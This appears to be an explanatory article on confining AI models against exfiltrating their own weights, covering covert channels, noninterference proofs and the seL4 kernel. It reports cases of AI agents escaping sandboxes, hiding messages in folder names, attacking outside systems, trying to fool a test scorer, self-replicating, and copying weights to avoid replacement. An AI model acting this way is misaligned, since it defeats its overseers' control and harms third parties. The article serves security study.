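# Whether an AI system can be confined against covert exfiltration of its own weights

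## The confinement problem applied to model weights

A large language model is a program that produces text based on a long list of numbers called its weights, or parameters. The developer sets the weights by training, stores them in a file, and leaves them fixed while the model is in use. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model, or retrain it for purposes the developer would have refused, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a protected system without permission. Self-exfiltration is the exfiltration of a model's weights through the model's own actions.

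Model weights can take up terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes) of storage. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the largest model with freely downloadable weights as of July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA, which distributes a compressed version. That many weights take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits each.

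Companies that sell access to a model run it on inference servers, which hold the weights and compute the answers. A server generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one using a pseudorandom number and appends it to the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this process is nearly repeatable. The same weights, text and random seed (the number that starts the pseudorandom sequence) should give the same token, with occasional exceptions because hardware does not always add numbers in the same order.

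Every token the server sends out therefore depends on the weights. The question is whether a system can use the weights to send useful answers to strangers and still be unable to send out the weights themselves. Computer scientists have studied the general form of this question since 1973 under the name "confinement", which means running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone but its authorised caller.

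### Lampson's customer and service

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) posed the problem for time-sharing computers, which ran many people's programs side by side. A customer gives private data to a service, a program someone else wrote and owns. The service may do its job badly, which at least leaves wrong outputs as evidence for a complaint, or it may leak the data to its owner, which the customer generally won't notice. Lampson wanted a way to run any service so that it could not leak. He did not require every program to work under confinement, and one that tried to escape might well get stuck.

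Lampson's note lists ways a service can leak data and sorts them into three kinds. One kind, the storage channel, uses state that one party can write and another can read. For example, the service might create a temporary file, which nobody can reasonably forbid because programs need working space, and give the service's owner permission to open it. The owner checks periodically for the file and copies the data before the service finishes and the file disappears.

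A legitimate channel is an output that the system is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for a service. The service's owner must get a copy, and the service can encode something about the customer's data in the amount. Lampson estimates that a strict format for bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more drastic measures.

The remaining kind, the covert channel, was never meant for communication. The service can make the whole machine slightly faster or slower by varying how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and another program on the machine can observe the change. This signal is noisy, but Lampson saw that noise would not protect the customer. Codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although noise makes transmission slower.

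Later writers classified leaks differently. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a review written forty years after Lampson's paper, describes how Richard Kemmerer counted leaks through file locks and device-busy flags as covert channels, and how John Wray then objected that many channels have aspects of both storage and timing. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for vendors and evaluators of secure systems for the US Department of Defense, lists five competing definitions of a covert channel. The most practical division is by mechanism, into storage channels and timing channels. A timing channel, such as Lampson's system-load example, leaks information through when something happens or how long it takes. Timing channels have proved much harder to deal with than storage channels.

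### The rules, from isolation to a bound

Lampson's rules all depend on the service keeping nothing between calls. Otherwise it could save the customer's data and hand it over the next time the service's owner called.

Given that, a program is confined if it makes no calls on any other program. Lampson called this rule of total isolation "quite impractical". It rules out requests to the operating system, since even a harmless-looking request can carry a signal. On some systems, for instance, nobody can write to a file while another program has it open for reading, so an outsider can detect when the confined program is reading it. The rule also excludes the implicit calls made when programs take turns on a processor or a disk.

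Transitivity is milder. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, cannot be confined in this way, so the customer has to trust it, and a supervisor that deserves the trust must block every channel. Somebody must first list them. Lampson thought the number large but finite, and also thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. This is the weakest point of the scheme, since a missing entry in the list undoes the guarantee. (Noninterference, the property that nothing one party does changes anything another party can observe, was a later attempt to replace the list with a theorem.)

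Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. Under masking, customers write their own bills, much as companies already do when they buy from one another. The vendor publishes its prices, and the customer calculates the total and sends a purchase order. The vendor can reject the order but cannot change the total to carry a message.

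A caller's specification limits a covert channel only if something makes the program follow it. Lampson's rule of enforcement therefore requires the supervisor to slow the program down or generate spurious disk accesses until its visible behaviour matches the specification. Lampson considered this conceptually straightforward but possibly wasteful of computing resources. Multicians, a website on the early time-sharing system Multics, gives an example. Two of the system's programmers had a working channel through memory and processor load that carried short messages about as fast as electronic mail. To close the processor part, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for the more highly classified programs and leave the processor idle whenever those programs did not need them.

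Lampson's last option is for customers who will accept some leakage. They can leave a covert channel in place and bound its capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

### What Lipner added

In 1975 Steven Lipner compared Lampson's channels with the access rules that military systems were adopting for classified data. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue University course slides, summarises his finding that a rule called the *-property ("star property") can close storage channels. The rule forbids a program with access to secret data from writing to anything less secret. The hard part is finding every object that can store something, which Lipner believed designers could do.

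Saltzer (1975) replied before Lipner had presented the paper. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* examines a second rule that Lipner had endorsed, the "high water mark", which gives every new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. Unauthorised users cannot open such a file, but if other programs can see that it exists, a confined program can send a 10-bit number by creating that many files, at most 1,023. The *-property appeared to avoid this problem because it also prevented the creation of files that others could detect. Access rules therefore close a storage channel only if they cover names, counts and existence as well as contents. Later systems support Lipner's argument within that limit. Crowell and colleagues judge that HiStar, an operating system that applies flow rules to memory and threads as well as files, handles storage channels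 well, while its timing channels fall outside the model.

Covert channels that use time are hard to close because every program has access to time. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give Lipner's reasoning that a program can sense time by reading a clock or counting its own instructions, and can affect the time other programs sense by waiting or working. A system could give each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity, but users could still measure real time with their watches. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007) quotes Lipner's view that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and the Purdue slides add that closing it may be impossible where programs share physical resources.

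From here on, a closed channel is one with zero capacity, and a bounded channel is one with a known upper limit above zero. The 1993 guide builds its whole procedure around this difference. It calls for finding the channels, determining the maximum rate of each, then eliminating it, limiting it or auditing its use, and producing evidence for all of this. The upper limit must be known, so a channel that looks slow only because nobody has yet found a faster way to use it is neither closed nor bounded.

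### The model in the place of the service

For an AI company, the confined program is the model, the secret is the model's own weights, and the authorised output is its answers. These parts do not exactly match those in Lampson's problem, and the differences make confinement harder.

In Lampson's confinement problem, the caller is the person who needs protection, so it is safe to let the caller determine the outputs, which Lampson calls masking. An AI company's model is called by strangers, any of whom may be the intended recipient of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues assume this in their analysis and let the outsider choose the prompts, random seeds and sampling settings. The operator must therefore do the masking instead, but cannot specify the correct output in advance without running the model.

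Lipner counted legitimate channels among the easy ones, which is fair for bills, but nobody can check a model's answer as exactly as a bill. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a variant of Lampson's story in which the customer cannot compute the bill and can only see that it is roughly plausible. Masking is then impossible, and the only guarantee left is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the channel's capacity per message times the number of messages. Most questions to a language model have many acceptable answers, and the choice among them can carry information.

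Certifying the program in advance might have protected Lampson's customer, but that isn't available for a model either. Schroeder de Witt argues that a learned program, unlike one written to a specification, generally has no complete description of correct behaviour to check it against. Keeping the program memoryless also helps less than it did in Lampson's case. It stopped a service from carrying one customer's data over to the next call, but a model's weights are present at every call. Lampson's transitivity rule still applies almost unchanged. If the model can run code or search the web, the operator has to confine those tools too or trust them.

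### Three adversaries

Much of the disagreement over whether weights can be secured comes from writers who have different attackers in mind.

One is an outside thief, a person or organisation that breaks in to copy the weights. The model plays no active part in the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analyses a patient, well-funded intruder who has reached the unencrypted weights but is not on the premises to carry out a drive, and so must send the weights over the network slowly enough to escape notice. The research organisation RAND grades defences by the strength of the thief they can withstand, on a five-level scale that Rinberg and colleagues adopt. Level 1 probably stops amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

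A different threat model assumes that the attacker controls the inference server that holds the weights and everything it sends, including each token of each answer. The attacker may well be an outside thief, but the defence no longer depends on how the server was taken over. If the server alters tokens to carry a message, the defender can detect the change because inference is nearly repeatable: a trusted machine recomputes a sample of answers and compares them with what the server sent. Rinberg and colleagues build on this under demanding assumptions: trustworthy verification code, tamper-evident logs, a secret choice of which answers to check, and no timing, cache or power channels.

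They note that their method does not cover a model that gives away its weights as "intended behavior". The remaining adversary is therefore the model itself, acting through its answers or its tools. Every token may be exactly what the weights produce, so recomputing it finds nothing wrong. Writers on AI safety have long discussed a related problem, "AI boxing", which asks whether people could safely confine a powerful system. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating malicious models at the level of hardware and system software, notes that RAND's analysis covers the theft of weights but not the more general problem of containing a malicious AI.

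*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected the attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. Breaking into another company's systems is different from copying out several terabytes of one's own weights, but the attack means that operators can no longer assume a model will act only where they intend. It also shows that the adversaries can overlap, since a model that could break into its own inference server would control the server's output as well.

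The 1993 guide deliberately leaves out administrators, whom the operator has to trust anyway and who have easier ways to disclose a secret than covert channels. The same goes for an employee who can walk out with a disk, so covert channels start to matter once the easier ways are blocked.

### How long a leak would take

The size of the weights is the defender's main advantage, and Rinberg and colleagues list it first. Copying a file of S bits through a channel that carries at most C bits per second takes at least S/C seconds. The table compares a 1 TB model (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) with the same model compressed to a sixteenth of its size and with a 256-bit cryptographic key.

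| Channel capacity | 1 TB of weights | Same weights, compressed 16 times | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | about 253,000 years | about 16,000 years | about 4 minutes |
| 1,000 bits per second | 253 years | 16 years | a quarter of a second |
| 1 million bits per second | 93 days | 6 days | under a millisecond |
| 1 billion bits per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | under a microsecond |

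The compressed column uses estimates from Brown and colleagues. They observed that a thief, unlike an operator, does not need the compressed model to run efficiently and can repair it afterwards with further training. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, they achieved roughly sixteenfold compression and lost 1.6 percent in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their upper figure of about 100 times is less well supported because it relies on measurements of how closely compressed weights match the originals in larger models, without the same test of the repaired model. Both figures are relative to 16 bits per weight, so a file that the operator already stores at 4 bits can be compressed much less. Compression changes every row of the table by one or two powers of ten, which matters greatly in the row for 1 million bits per second and hardly at all in the top row.

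A slower theft gives defenders more time to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' simple model, the operator has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. With an illustrative p of 1 percent, a 93-day leak succeeds about 39 percent of the time and a six-day leak about 94 percent. Rinberg and colleagues add that a copy that takes months or years to complete may be worthless by the time it is finished. They also imagine a faster theft, in which 10,000 compromised servers each send one ten-thousandth of the file. At 1,000 bits per second per server, this cuts the 253 years in the table to about nine days. A bound on one machine's leak rate is therefore of little use unless the total rate across machines is also bounded.

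The last column shows why a slow channel is not always safe. Schroeder de Witt's main claim is that a limit on leaked bits need not limit harm when the sender can choose which bits to send. If most of the harm comes from a single fact, a sender who shares enough background knowledge with the receiver can use the whole channel to send that fact, and in the extreme case one bit is enough. Ordinary capacity limits still work when the harm is spread thinly over many bits. Weights are close to the ideal case, and Brown and colleagues accordingly assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. Passwords and keys are at the other extreme, and an operator can unintentionally turn the large secret into a small one. If outsiders already have an encrypted copy of the weights, they need only the key, and a channel that would take 253,000 years to leak the file can leak the key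 in about four minutes.

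## What a model would need to send out its own weights

To send out its own weights, a model, like a human thief, would need access to a computer that can read the weight file. It cannot recite the weights, because the inference server computes with them but they never appear in the text the model reads. If a user asks a model for its ten-thousandth weight, it can only make up a plausible number. Outsiders can train an imitation of a model on a large enough collection of its answers, but this does not give them the original weights.

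Many models can use a computer. An agent is a model connected to a program called a harness, which runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text the model reads. The commands usually run on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. For example, a Claude or GPT agent working on a customer's laptop has access to the laptop's files, but its weights stay in a data centre. Someone who downloads a model with freely available weights can run everything on one machine, where the agent can copy its own weights like any other file.

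### The conditions and the safeguards against them

To send out its weights, a model needs read access to them, a channel with enough capacity, and a receiver. Somebody also needs the hardware to run the copy. A safeguard that reliably removed read access, the channel or the receiver would be enough on its own to prevent exfiltration.

Read access means permission to open the files or control of a server that has loaded them. Operators can remove it by running agents' commands on machines with no route to the weights, and by restricting which accounts can open the files. They can also encrypt the files, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights before computing with them, so encryption doesn't protect them from a model that has taken over its own inference server.

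Cutting the network connection removes the channel. An inference server that answers customers needs some connection, so its operator can only narrow the channel, for instance with an upload limit, an enforced cap on how much data may leave.

The receiver could be an online storage account, a hacked machine or a willing person. Operators can list the addresses a machine may contact and block the rest. This works only if nothing on the list forwards data elsewhere, which is Lampson's transitivity rule again.

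Developers have the least control over hardware, because other people own most of it, but the size of the largest models helps by limiting where a copy could run. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 AI chips with 80 GB of memory each, so the model could not run on a hacked office computer. A state or a company with its own data centre could still run it, and a copy can be stored until the hardware is available.

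Monitoring removes none of these conditions, but it gives the operator a chance to interrupt a slow transfer.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have mostly studied these conditions through self-replication, in which a model sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, covers four skills: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Claude's own weights were on servers it could not reach, so any weights it moved in these tests were stand-ins. RepliBench also scored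 the skills separately, and a model with an even chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 6 percent of the time.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps in sequence in more than 1,000 runs. In the basic version, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine and install a working model there. The second machine ran a web application with one easily exploited vulnerability and no other defences. The researchers prompted the agent to carry out the attack and the copying, and a run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not do that, so the researchers gave them the weights of the largest Qwen model to copy instead.

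| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 of 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | stand-in | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | stand-in | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
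| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | stand-in | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | stand-in | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | stand-in | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | stand-in | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and for some models this makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33 percent of the runs it accepted but only 15 percent of all its runs. The samples are small, but the Claude family's rise from 6 to 81 percent within nine months is too large to be chance. Both companies have since built stronger models, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

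In a separate trial, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third machine then did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At 16 bits per weight, the model is 54 GB, so transferring it three times in that period requires an average of about 134 million bits per second. The full 16-bit version of Kimi K3 is roughly 100 times larger.

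The researchers supplied most of what a model would need. The weights were in readable files on the agent's own machine, and the target was reachable over the network and had suitable chips. The agents had to hack the target to make it a receiver, then get the copy running. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it accepted, but the sub-agent it started to do the copying located the weights in only 26 percent, even though they were stored on the agent's machine. In some runs the agent, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across, which was sensible because they were already public. The results are good evidence that models can find a receiver and use its hardware, but almost no evidence about whether a model could reach weights that its developer is guarding.

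The prompts in these experiments told the models to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would try to without being told. Air and colleagues cite two studies that looked at this. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models attempted to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when they learned that they would be replaced. Nobody had told those models to copy themselves, but the researchers had built the scenario to see whether they would, and the "weights" were a stand-in file.

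Developers now put less emphasis on replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards for models capable of replication, but the 2026 version drops replication from the list of capabilities that require them. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's release no longer depends on the result of a replication test.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

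News reports in 2026 described several different events as AI "escaping". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. A model breaks in when it enters someone else's system without authorisation, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment meant to contain it. Sourbut wrote in October that both had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". A model can break out and attack a stranger's server while its weights stay where they were, and the developer can still shut it down. Once a copy of the weights is running on hardware that the developer does not control, the developer can no longer shut down that copy.

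In the incidents at Anthropic, Claude models broke into systems without first having to escape confinement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on July 30, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In all four incidents, the models were doing hacking exercises, built by an outside partner, that required them to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

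In seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, four models attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

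None of the outcomes Anthropic describes involved copying weights. An open internet connection gives a model a channel and many possible receivers, but the model would still need to obtain the file. The incidents do show how easily a safeguard can be lost. The isolation depended on a setting. The operator and the partner assumed it was in place when it was not, and the prompt was written on that assumption. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

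In other cases, the agents had no barrier to break through. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes AISI's August report that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted real people and organisations during tests, including by trying to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had entered outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because nothing seems to have restricted these agents from hacking outside servers. If that is right, these agents also broke into outside systems without having to escape confinement.

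### The breakout at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a breakout. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a hacking test in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could request software packages from a shared internal service. They found a previously unknown vulnerability in that service and used it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

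This was a failure of transitivity, since OpenAI had confined the agents but not the service they were allowed to call. The same service gave them a storage channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents created folders in the service's cache, using only the permissions needed to install packages, and put their messages in the folder names. Saltzer had warned in 1975 that names and the mere existence of files could carry information past access rules.

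About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The aim of the attack was not self-copying, so it is weak evidence of how far the same agents would have got if they had tried to copy themselves.

Some of the conditions for self-exfiltration were nonetheless in place. The agents could reach the internet, and they had somewhere to send data because someone had accidentally exposed the credentials for an account on an outside storage service. OpenAI reports that the agents used this account to store credentials and attack tools. They also downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's Hugging Face account. A 1 TB model is nearly 1,400 times as large as that file, but its size is an obstacle mainly if the operator limits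 or monitors traffic.

Read access to weights is harder to judge. OpenAI's summary of what the agents took from Hugging Face does not include model weights. On July 19, agents in a later test gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI, along with access tokens for the service that manages its passwords and keys. Whether that access could have led to weights would depend on where OpenAI stored them and which keys protected them. By July 23, two weeks after the agents in the Hugging Face attack first reached the internet, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible, moved their weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys. These steps take away read access, and a careful operator would take them whether or not a copy had left.

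OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using the package service to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. After the agents' activity brought the service down on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, patched the paths it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

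None of the year's publicly reported cases was a full escape. In another 2026 incident, an Anthropic model called Mythos got out of a sandbox, but Air and colleagues say that it transferred no weights. At the end of November, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorted the year's headlines into the OpenAI breakout, the Anthropic misconfiguration, a weakness involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study. None of the four involved copied weights. The lack of reported cases offers limited reassurance, because operators have been slow to notice much more conspicuous events. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. If a model copied out its weights, there might be no outside victim to report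 it.

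## Noninterference proofs and the seL4 kernel

Lampson's scheme depends on a complete list of channels. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a definition of security that needs no list. The definition compares two runs of the same system from start to finish. In one run, the party that knows the secret does whatever it likes. The other run is identical except that all of that party's actions are removed. If an observer sees the same thing in both, and this holds for every possible run, the system satisfies noninterference. The party that knows the secret then has no channel to the observer, not even one that nobody thought to look for, provided that the description of the system is accurate.

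Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states the definition for a machine that moves from state to state as the parties perform actions and receive outputs. Write s₀ for the initial state, α for a sequence of actions, and purge(α) for the same sequence without the secret party's actions. The machine is secure if, for every α and every action a that the observer might perform next,

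output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a).

Rushby describes the action a as an experiment. The observer performs it and tries to work out from the result what happened earlier. In a secure machine, no such experiment can distinguish the two histories.

Access rules such as the *-property describe a mechanism instead of a result, and a system can obey them and still leak information. Rushby cites two of the rules that Bell and La Padula wrote for changing permissions on Multics. These rules allowed leaks because their model did not treat the table of permissions as an object, so it did not restrict information that passed through it.

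### A two-party example

Suppose High, who knows a secret, and Low, who must not learn it, share a disk with four blocks. Each can take a free block or give one back, and a request for a block returns "done" or "full". Neither can read the other's blocks, so the system satisfies any access rule that covers only contents. If High takes all four blocks and Low then requests one, Low gets "full". Without High's actions, Low would have got "done". The system therefore fails the noninterference test, and High can signal to Low by filling the disk or leaving it empty.

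One repair is to give each party two blocks of its own. The answers Low gets then depend only on how many blocks Low holds, so deleting High's actions cannot change them. This wastes space, because Low may get the answer "full" while High's blocks are empty.

There are infinitely many runs to check, so Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem replaces checks on whole runs with checks on single steps. In Rushby's version, the person doing the proof first decides which states look alike to each party. In the disk example, two states look alike to Low if Low holds the same number of blocks in both. The proof must then establish three conditions. Low must get the same output in any two states that look alike to Low (output consistency). An action by High must not change how the state looks to Low (local respect). Any action performed in two states that look alike to Low must lead to two states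 that still look alike to Low (step consistency).

These conditions are enough because they keep the full run and the purged run looking the same to Low. Both runs start from the same state. When High acts, only the full run changes state, and local respect ensures that Low sees no difference. When Low acts, both runs change state, and step consistency ensures that they still look the same to Low. They therefore look the same to Low at the end, so by output consistency Low's last action returns the same output in both.

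The disk with separate blocks meets all the conditions. The shared disk fails output consistency, because Low can hold no blocks in two states and get "full" in one and "done" in the other. Adding the number of free blocks to Low's view would fix that, but then High's actions would change Low's view and local respect would fail. No other definition of the views would meet all the conditions either. Rushby proved that every secure system has a definition that does, so a system without one is insecure.

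### When some information has to flow

Plain noninterference requires that a secret have no influence on what an observer sees. An inference server cannot satisfy this if the secret is the weights and the observer is a user, because the user would have to receive the same answers whatever the weights were, which would make the model useless.

Rushby discusses an older machine with a similar difficulty, a controller that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Plaintext messages arrive at the Red side. Their bodies go through an encryption unit, Crypto. Their headers go through a Bypass, because the network's switches have to read them. The Black side recombines the two and sends them out. Red may affect Crypto and the Bypass, and these may affect Black, but Red may not affect Black directly. Such a policy is intransitive, meaning that permission for A to affect B and for B to affect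 C does not imply permission for A to affect C.

Under the plain definition, "Red may not affect Black" would block every message from Red to Black. Haigh and Young found a satisfactory alternative in the 1980s. They keep a Red action in the comparison run if Crypto or the Bypass acts after it, and delete it otherwise. Black may therefore see an effect of Red's action if Crypto acts after Red and before Black looks, but not if Crypto acts only before Red. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at intransitive policies was wrong, and Rushby argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was wrong too. Rushby then had a computer check the proof of a replacement.

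An inference server behind a filter on outgoing traffic has the same layout as the encryption controller. A proof of intransitive noninterference could establish that information can leave the server only through the filter. This would be very useful because it would rule out forgotten side routes, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited, but it would not limit what the filter lets through. Rushby calls specifying what Crypto and the Bypass must do "a separate problem", and for a model that problem includes every answer it gives.

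Noninterference can also be stricter than secrecy requires. Purdue University's lecture slides *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* give the example of a system that combines a secret message with random bits from another secret user and passes the result to Low. Low learns nothing about the message because the bits are random, but deleting the message changes the string Low receives, so the system fails noninterference. David Sutherland proposed a weaker condition, nondeducibility, which requires only that whatever Low sees be compatible with everything High might have done. The system meets this condition because any string Low receives could have come from any message. It would still meet the condition if the "random" bits were 0 in 99 percent of cases, although Low could then read nearly all of the message. Nondeducibility considers only which messages are possible, not how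 probable each one is, so a system could satisfy it and still let a thief obtain a valuable copy of a model with 99 percent of its bits correct.

### Why one run is not enough

Some security rules apply to each run of a program separately. One example, from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), is that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. One run is enough to show a violation, and a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program at the forbidden write.

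A single run, however, cannot show that a system violates noninterference. In the disk example, a log in which Low asks for a block and gets "full" doesn't reveal a leak, because a system that always answered "full" could produce the same log and would be secure. Showing the leak requires a second run in which Low does the same things but High behaves differently, and Low gets "done". Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty, and every information-flow policy they examined is one.

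For some of these policies, two runs are enough to reveal a violation. Verifiers can check these policies by self-composition, in which they join two copies of the program, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove that the public outputs always match. This turns a question about pairs of runs into one about single runs of the doubled program, for which standard methods exist. Other policies are harder to test. Generalized noninterference extends the definition to systems that make unpredictable choices, and no finite collection of unfinished runs can refute it, because some secure system could always have produced those runs.

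A monitor on a live inference server observes only one run. It can enforce an upload limit and raise an alarm at suspicious behaviour, but it cannot establish from the log alone that the answers contain no hidden data about the weights. The natural comparison would be a run with different weights, but its answers would differ even if neither run contained hidden data.

A policy that compares runs can hold for a specification but fail for a program that follows it. Specifications usually leave some choices to the programmer. If a policy applies to each run separately, this is safe, because the program does only things that the specification already allowed. Clarkson and Schneider give an example of how this can fail for hyperproperties, which include policies that compare runs. Their system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the specification does not determine which. Both 0 and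 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the specification meets the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit also follows the specification, but it leaks the secret.

A rule that a server should "draw the next token at random" leaves open the same kind of choice, so Rinberg and colleagues recompute answers from a known random seed.

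### The proof for seL4

A kernel, which Lampson called the supervisor, decides which program runs and controls access to memory and devices. An error in the kernel can undo the protection of every program that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it does only these basic jobs and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose kernel. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that make up seL4, whereas earlier proofs covered hand-written models of a kernel and could have been invalidated by a mistake in the actual code.

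The proof divides the machine into partitions, each with its own memory and programs. A partition can hold a complete copy of Linux. Programs use capabilities to refer to everything the kernel manages. A capability combines a reference to an object with a set of rights, and no program can forge one. When the machine starts, an initial program creates the partitions, hands out the capabilities that define which partitions may communicate with which others, and then deletes itself.

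Murray and colleagues assume that all the software outside the kernel is malicious and cooperates to break the policy. The attacker knows the kernel's code and the whole configuration, and may execute any instructions and make any request to the kernel. It lacks only the contents of the partitions it is trying to learn about. These assumptions are reasonable for a model that might try to escape, since they put no limit on how clever the confined software is.

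The seL4 proof establishes a variant of noninterference called nonleakage, which von Oheimb introduced in *Information Flow Control Revisited*. Nonleakage compares two machine states that agree on everything a partition is allowed to learn about and may differ everywhere else. After any number of steps from each, the partition's own contents must still agree. The comparison doesn't delete any actions, because seL4's partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that every partition may know. A partition can therefore learn that its neighbour has had a turn, but not what the neighbour did or what data it holds, which makes nonleakage suitable for stored secrets such as weights.

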